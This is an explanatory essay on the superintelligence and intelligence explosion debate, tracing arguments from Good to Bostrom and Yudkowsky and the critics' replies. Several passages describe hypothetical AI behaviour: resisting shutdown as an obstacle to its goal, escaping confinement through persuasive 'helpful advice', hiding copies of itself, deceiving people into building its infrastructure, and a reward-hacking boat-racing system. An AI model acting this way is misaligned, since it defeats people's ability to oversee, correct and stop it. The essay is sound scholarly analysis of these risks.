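# Why some researchers consider superintelligence and intelligence explosion arguments harmful speculation

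## What do the superintelligence arguments say, and what do critics object to?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. According to the superintelligence argument, AI that can design better AI would improve itself faster and faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. It would then far surpass humans and possibly escape their control. In the most serious version of the argument, the result is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

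The intelligence explosion argument has had more practical influence than most philosophical arguments. The philosopher David Thorstad, who opposes it, credits it with helping to move philanthropic money from global health and development towards preventing an AI catastrophe (Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*; "singularity" is another common name for the explosion). Some opponents think the premises lack support. Others think that repeating the argument damages public debate, policy or AI research itself. Many think both and make the two objections in a single sentence, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

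### From Good's last invention to a bestseller

In a 1959 IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. He said the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

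Later writers quote a passage from a second paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which some date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations often omit. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the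 twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the trend in computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw Good's last invention as a threat because an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, a point he thought Good had missed. He also argued that locking the machine up would not help, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

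The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he gave it an optimistic meaning, an end to ageing, hunger, poverty and pollution. He predicted it would happen in 2045, based on the steady doubling of computing power. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) sees an obvious weakness in equating intelligence with processing power, but he agrees with Kurzweil that people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

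Academic philosophers mostly ignored these arguments until David Chalmers gave them a version they could examine step by step. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that there will be AI at the level of an average human, that within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that within decades of that there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of will or active prevention. He explained that he made the argument formal so that opponents could see exactly what they have to deny.

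Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with a theory of the resulting machine's goals. Thorstad reads Bostrom as expecting the rise to superintelligence to take between minutes and a few years, too little time for rivals to catch up. One project would gain a decisive lead, and its machine could become the world's only real decision-maker.

The best-known and bleakest recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was a New York Times bestseller, according to *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The title states the book's thesis, but the book relies less on the feedback loop than earlier versions did. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone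 Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster than people and work around the clock. *The Problem*, on MIRI's website, likewise gives self-improvement as one of several reasons to expect AI to pass the human level. Another is that an AI can get ten times the computing power from ten times the chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the human brain. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore undermine most of Good's argument but much less of Yudkowsky and Soares's.

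### Five premises

In its full form the argument needs five premises:

1. AI becomes as good as people at designing AI.
2. Each improvement speeds the next.
3. This continues far beyond the human level.
4. The resulting system may have goals that conflict with ours.
5. It could prevail against us.

The first three premises support the claim of an intelligence explosion, and the last two support the claim that it would be dangerous. "Recursive self-improvement" refers to the feedback loop in premises 1 and 2, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build its own successor.

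Good's passage does not by itself establish premise 2, because a series of machines that each design a better one can still improve slowly. If every generation took twice as long to build as the one before, improvement would never end, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Chalmers gives the opposite case. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10 percent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, comes to four years, so infinitely many generations would be built in that time.

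Chalmers adds that the infinity is physically impossible. For him the serious question is premise 3, whether the process could go far beyond the human level before reaching a limit. He thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to what physics allows. Current defenders of the idea attach conditions to it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), writes that the feedback loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions, and that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest.

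Because the premises form a chain, moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance, which is still far too high a risk. Published estimates vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene forcefully and soon. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

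### Why its goals might conflict with ours

Premise 4 usually rests on two theses that Bostrom named. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of an AI that could have any amount of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If Bostrom is right, a machine will not necessarily become good as it becomes more intelligent.

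The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In MIRI's example, an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. Even without fearing death or disliking people, the AI would treat anyone in its way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall. Anyone trying to switch it off would also be an obstacle, because it can't move the ball once it stops running.

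Both theses are more modest than the conclusions people often draw from them. Bostrom states the first as a claim about which minds are possible, and he notes that it does not cover how easy any given mind would be to build. The second concerns many agents in many situations. Neither describes the systems that companies will produce. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with this point. Human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems, so a fact about goals in general may be true but irrelevant.

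Yudkowsky and Soares try to close the gap by describing how AI is trained. They argue that developers grow a modern AI rather than engineer it part by part. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, and the resulting system may pursue something other than what the training rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who found energy-rich food. That left humans with a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sucralose, which contains no energy. Small mismatches like this occur in AI. Bales and colleagues describe a system that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. The case is good evidence that developers can miss their target, but weaker evidence that a far more capable system would miss by enough to endanger anyone.

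The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept orthogonality for Bostrom's narrow kind of intelligence but argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues are unpersuaded because many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their goals in this way.

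The legal scholar Peter Salib raises another objection, which Bales and colleagues also report. If controlling an AI's goals is as hard as premise 4 claims, an AI has a reason to avoid the self-improvement in premise 2, because it might not be able to control its successor's goals. The objection is weaker when a company and its engineers decide to build the next model and the AI only helps.

### Risks that need no explosion

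A good deal of what people call AI risk does without premises 2 and 3. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two pathways to extinction that often get mixed up. One runs through accidents and misuse. In 2022, for instance, researchers took an AI system meant for finding medicines and showed that it could as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. A terrorist with such a tool supplies the goal and the malice. The AI need not improve itself, want anything or outwit anyone, so premises 4 and 5 fall away as well. (Whether weapons of this sort could actually kill everyone is a separate matter. Thorstad points to growing agreement that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe.)

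The other pathway is AI that pursues goals of its own, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. Bales and colleagues treat the danger of power-seeking AI and the singularity as two separate arguments. Very capable systems might gain power through their numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand it to them, as when an army gives an AI control of its drones. Carlsmith makes an argument of this type based on ordinary abilities such as hacking, acquiring money and gaining social influence.

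Thorstad commends these efforts but lists three problems they still have to address. Slower progress gives rival projects time to compete and gives humanity time to learn and react. Weaker systems might cause a financial disaster or misfire a weapon, but someone has to show how they would go on to destroy humanity. A more distant threat also weakens the case for acting today, because safety work on present systems may not apply to their successors. Dropping premises 2 and 3 therefore makes the argument easier to believe at the start, but it then relies more on premise 5.

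Present harms, the damage that existing AI systems already do through biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and the like, depend on none of the five.

### Two charges

Critics make two objections, which call for different kinds of evidence. The first is that the premises are unwarranted. Settling this requires evidence about what intelligence is, how AI research progresses and what trained systems end up doing. The second is that making the argument does harm, for example by drawing attention away from present harms, strengthening AI companies or encouraging a race. To settle that, one has to find out what journalists, legislators, investors and researchers did that they would not have done without the argument.

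Critics often object both that the claim is speculative and that it distracts from present concerns, though a person can hold either view without the other. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative, and complained that it takes the focus away from what matters now.

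Müller thinks that nobody has investigated the assumptions behind the singularity in enough detail, and he criticizes Kurzweil and Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single scale on which every agent has a place. He still thinks discussing the risk is justified, even for people who consider it very improbable, because the stakes are high and those people could be wrong.

The arguments could do great harm even if all five premises are true. A government that comes to believe them can try to stop everyone from building superintelligence, or it can try to build it first. Vinge, who believed them, thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. Readers who accept this have a reason to race, and the race would be more dangerous if the premises were true. Mistaken arguments could also do some good, if they led companies to test their systems more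 carefully.

The charges of speculation and harm have to be weighed together, because most people would accept some harm from a warning that is probably right but very little from one that is almost certainly wrong. Calling the arguments speculative doesn't show how likely they are to be right. Chalmers calls his own discussion necessarily speculative, but holds that one can still reason about speculative outcomes with some rigour.

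### Who the critics are

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna work in AI ethics, which studies how AI systems and the companies behind them affect people now. They make the second charge most forcefully. At the RightsCon conference in June 2023, Gebru described talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat prophecies of doom and utopia as two forms of the same hype. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks) to a group of movements they call TESCREAL.

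In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades to spread, because organisations change slowly, and they think people can stay in control throughout. They worry about AI's risks but reject superintelligence as a guide to policy.

Among philosophers, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that premises 2 and 3 assume, while Müller disputes the argument's underlying idea of intelligence. Thorstad has also made the second charge, and Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post by him on how companies and politicians use existential risk to deflect attention from more immediate failures.

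Several prominent AI researchers doubt the danger on technical grounds. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, rejects premise 4. She told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects AI to improve gradually, with people correcting its faults as they go.

Some people in industry and government who doubt these arguments want less regulation. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expressed scepticism about speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Gebru shares their doubt but wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly for what they do today.

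### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found little sign that disagreement over existential risk from AI comes down to values. The researchers used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from a single speaker, and found that 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the root of each contradiction. Beliefs about causes accounted for 40 percent of the roots, forecasts for 26 percent, disputes about present facts for 19 percent, and values for 11 percent. The share for present facts was half of what one would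 expect from how much the guests talked about facts.

The guests of one podcast are an unrepresentative sample, and its conversations lean towards science and technology. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project that reached the same result after bringing opposing experts together for months, which gave them ample opportunity to state their values. Both studies compare people who fear the danger with people who do not, so they are relevant to the first charge, but neither examined whether talking about the danger does harm.

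Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence, which is a dispute over premise 4. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control it. In six chains of reasoning, they argued that AI lacks the drives to do existential harm because it is a product of human design, not evolution. Pessimists see AI as a process that develops in ways its makers can't foresee. Their most common story, found in 14 chains, was of a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans.

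The researchers' worked example pairs LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, both of whom appeared on the podcast in 2024. The two men agree about the current state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable. Contrary to premise 2, LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. Contrary to premise 5, he also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor gains a lasting advantage and people's own AI assistants can fend off hostile ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that, unlike mistakes in defending computer networks, losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible.

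## Do the arguments rest on a sound idea of intelligence?

The five premises depend on what "intelligence" means. Premises 2 and 3 treat it as a quantity that can grow faster and faster. Premise 4 separates it from goals, so a brilliant machine could pursue an absurd goal. Premise 5 links it to power over people. Critics dispute all three ideas. Their objections to the first idea weaken forecasts of explosive growth more than they weaken the claim that a machine could far surpass people.

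### Does one scale fit all minds?

Müller objects to the single scale of intelligence that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume, and adds that neither discusses intelligence at length in his book. It is hard to rank a chess program and a six-year-old on a single scale. The program wins at chess, the child is better at nearly everything else, and their overall order depends on how much weight each skill gets. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also think it too reductive to express human intelligence as a score on a set of tasks.

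The AI researcher François Chollet thinks such scores measure the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns training data, computing power and built-in knowledge into skills. If two programs reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A company that improves its model by training it on ten times as much data may not have made it more intelligent in this sense. It may still have made it more dangerous, because the danger comes from what a system can do, however efficiently it learned.

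Defenders of the superintelligence argument don't need to assume that intelligence lies on a single scale. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and takes "more intelligent" to mean better on at least one of them and no worse on the others. This leaves many pairs unranked, including the chess program and the child. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a full ranking, because one can check it domain by domain. An intelligence explosion is harder to defend, because the claim that intelligence is accelerating requires a numerical measure of it.

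### The trouble with putting numbers on it

The best computer circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He asks anyone who accepts that figure to explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. He also asks why a machine a few thousand times more intelligent than a person should have godlike powers. Measured by hardware, computers had already improved by a much larger factor by 2022 without gaining such powers.

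Thorstad thinks intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly, as if each doubling of computing power added one point to a score. Gaining ten points would then take about a thousand times the original computing power, and gaining twenty would take about a million times. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

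Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* exposes a weakness in the evidence from games, which is that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one of winning, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a third each year and tenfold over eight years.

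Ord's point applies to only part of Thorstad's evidence. Forecasters measure their errors in degrees and their lead times in days, and neither scale is logarithmic. It also isn't obvious that odds are the better scale for chess. A program that improves its odds from a hundred to one to a thousand to one has become ten times stronger in one sense, but its win rate has risen only from 99 to 99.9 percent. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural. If he is right, neither Thorstad's Elo ratings nor his opponents' odds can show whether intelligence grows slowly or fast.

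The choice of scale also affects claims about super-exponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve. A quantity that grows as *e* to the power *t*² is super-exponential, but its logarithm, *t*², grows only quadratically. Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity grows without limit as that date approaches, so does its logarithm, so growth that is singular in odds is also singular in ratings.

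Even so, some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially and consistently. METR introduced the time horizon the year after his paper appeared, and it is a candidate.

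Ord compares it to the average time between failures, a measure engineers use. A system that makes one random error every 10 hours will complete about 90 percent of one-hour tasks without a mistake. At one error every 100 hours the figure is 99 percent, and at one every 1,000 hours it is 99.9 percent. The time between errors can grow without limit, but the success rate can't rise above 100 percent.

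An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, however long the task. The system might still be unable to learn on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. METR's tasks stop at 16 hours of human work, and METR says its current test can't estimate longer horizons. A rising time horizon is good evidence that AI can do longer pieces of work, but even a sharp rise need not mean an intelligence explosion.

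### Is skill at AI research enough?

One way around these difficulties is to make the argument without relying on general intelligence. In a blog post, *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher calls the question of whether general intelligence exists a red herring. He follows Chalmers, who argued that an explosion needs only some ability that amplifies itself and correlates with other abilities of practical importance. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. A machine good at AI research could build one that is better at it, whether or not either machine can be ranked on a universal scale of intelligence. Thorstad agrees that the case may be restated this way.

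But the restatement makes one of Chalmers's arguments harder to use. To show that small gains in a designer can produce large gains in what it designs, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference between the two was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. Restating the argument in terms of design ability doesn't fix the example, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that he was only slightly better at design than the average person.

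A machine could become superb at AI research while its "other abilities", such as persuasion, strategy or running a factory, stay mediocre. Premise 5 would then have little support. Ord gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. He thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. AI research itself is only partly checkable, since a program can time another program's training run but can't so easily tell whether a research question was worth asking. Researchers will have to test how far skill spreads from one field to another, because no definition of intelligence will settle it.

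### Could a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021; printed in *Ratio* in 2022), Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent, cannot be combined with the prediction of an uncontrollable superintelligence, because "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. The prediction is about general intelligence, which covers all human abilities and more, while the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning, so Müller and Cannon try to repair this one by using a single meaning throughout.

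Some critics argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, as people do when they give up some of their goals and act on new ones. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A superintelligence should be able to do the same, so these critics doubt the orthogonality thesis.

If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the thesis holds, but the danger becomes harder to explain. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. In the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's story, a chess computer works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon point out that the computer has to step outside the game to reach these conclusions. They compare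 a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous machine would need the general's kind of intelligence, but it is then unclear why it would never question whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that a highly capable but narrow AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

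Häggström replies that the Go program can have all of these thoughts but will reject some of them. A highly intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to say yes. Likewise, a program that values only victories at Go can consider whether killing everyone is bad, but it will answer no unless the killing would make it win fewer games.

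The same reasoning would lead a machine to keep its goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by the number of paperclips that would result, so it keeps the one it has. It would change its goal only in special cases, such as if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in sight, but offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it took up conservation. Even this decision uses only instrumental reasoning, and Häggström concludes that the argument for existential risk needs no other kind of intelligence.

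This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, since a machine could be able to question its goals and still have no motive to change them. But the reply assumes a machine with one clear and stable final goal, and Häggström concedes that his reasoning here is a little circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that its goal would then never have been just to make paperclips. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether real systems will have goals of this kind. Häggström attributes people's changes of heart to confusion about what they want, but a system trained on a vast and inconsistent record of human writing might be just as confused about its goals.

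Häggström makes a larger concession about ethics. He accepts that the paperclip machine would give up its goal if three contested claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, and thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare us. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have strong reason to turn human brains into some material that feels more pleasure per kilogram, a case that Bostrom discusses.

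The philosopher Leonard Dung addresses the last of the three claims in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Many specialists in the nature of morality hold views of this kind. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Dung argues that even the strongest version of the view about motivation offers no protection. A professor could write excellent papers on why killing is wrong without caring at all about killing. Philosophers who hold the view allow that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges killing to be wrong. Likewise, a superintelligence could give flawless ethical advice and then kill everyone, and these philosophers would only add that its moral judgements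 had not been genuine.

Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise a score that its developers have chosen. The method can make a system extremely good at raising nearly any score, even a trivial one such as the points in a video game. If the score determines the system's goal, which Dung thinks plausible, then skill and goals already vary independently. He leaves open whether training on just any score could teach a system the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. Peter Railton, another philosopher, suspects that it could not. Drawing partly on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Railton suggests that responsiveness to moral considerations and to evidence may develop together, so that removing one would damage the other.

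*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes this argument further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. According to the paper, evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence in animals is a neutral tool, but it is less reassuring about machines. Companies do not produce AI by natural selection in the wild, and an organism whose values help it flourish can still be indifferent or hostile to everyone else.

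*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) instead challenges the definition, arguing that equating intelligence with skill at reaching goals is itself a value judgement. It argues that people who accept this definition will build machines that can't question their designers' aims, and that the ability to decide which goals are worth pursuing could also count as intelligence. This deserves attention as advice about what to build, though a machine that can dissent from its designers' goals may also dissent from good ones. It does little to answer the warning about superintelligence, because an effective and indifferent machine would be dangerous whether or not people called it intelligent.

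So the orthogonality thesis holds up as a claim about which minds are possible. Most writers rely on instrumental convergence to argue that a machine is also likely to be dangerous, and Häggström's account of why a machine would protect its goal relies on it too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk.

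### Does intelligence bring power?

An extremely intelligent machine might have no power to act on the world. People who think it would soon gain that power often appeal to nature, where more intelligent species supposedly drive less intelligent ones to extinction. Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence does not decide such extinctions. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence and that mass extinctions do not favour intelligent species.

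These facts refute a bad analogy, but premise 5 doesn't depend on it. The premise requires only that enough intelligence would let the wrong machine defeat people. That can be true even if unintelligent things also cause extinctions and intelligent species die out early. Humans are the only species known to have wiped out less intelligent ones. This is a single case, but it counts against the view that intelligence has little to do with power.

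Richards and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on AI's dependence on people. One species can wipe out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that AI can do none of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and protect people, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. To manage without us, it would need a fully automated economy, from the mines to the chip factories, and in 2023 the researchers saw robotics advancing far more slowly than software. People could notice the danger and stop at every step towards such an economy, or when deciding whether to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

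The psychologist Steven Pinker granted that one can always imagine an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer, but said the solution was "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

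Swoboda and colleagues turned these remarks into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to get past several checkpoints:

- People would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the resources it runs on.
- They would have to automate the whole economy.
- They would have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They would have to fail to shut it down.

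At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues think every checkpoint after the first comes too late, because a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion with convincing fakes and hack into weapons facilities. It could also prepare for an attempt to switch it off by hiding copies of itself around the world, or by embedding itself so deeply in power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

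Most of these powers follow from Bostrom's definition, since it covers planning, persuasion and hacking. But being better than people at something does not guarantee success at it. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could not predict chaotic systems and could still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. The dispute is over whether humanity's head start is large enough, which can't be settled by definition.

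The argument from dependence also has a gap. An AI that needs people to build its power stations could pay or deceive them into doing so without their knowing whom they are working for. Richards and colleagues consider manipulation and recommend preparing for it as people do for email scams, through education and better software. That would help against today's systems, but it is a weak defence against something assumed to be far more persuasive than any human. Dependence therefore gives a machine a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needs them, but not to leave them in charge. A permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

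The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising. It works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and if everyone able to build one agrees not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. AI models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings sometimes yield plausible but wrong explanations. As for agreement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. No leading AI company joined it. Pinker's advice would be enough if one person were deciding, but a company that follows it has no assurance that its rivals will.

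## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Premise 2 is that each improvement in AI speeds the next, and premise 3 is that this continues far beyond the human level. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most defenders of the intelligence explosion argument therefore predict hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

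In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that hardly anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, so critics have to do more than point out that nothing grows forever.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for explosive growth

Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Seventy-three such generations would bring a thousandfold gain.

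His evidence is the comparison between Turing and an average person, which confuses intelligence with design ability, as the previous section described. Thorstad also objects that the comparison concerns one moment in the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and still doubt that it would hold for seventy generations in a row.

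Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the speed at which intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If a machine contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one more unit. His figures of 7.5, 17.9 and 18 months match a starting point at which the machine and people each do half of the design work.

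Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls is Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that systems have doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capability as the last, so constant effort would mean that improvement was getting easier. Thorstad replies that hardware has improved much faster than anything resembling intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, the semiconductor industry needed eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of doubling.

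Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. This is wrong for chips, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. By 2014, the industry was using eighteen times the effort to add millions of times as many transistors to each chip, so each extra transistor took far less effort. Thorstad's better objection is that transistors are not intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, the industry was using eighteen times the effort for the same gain, and recalcitrance had risen eighteenfold.

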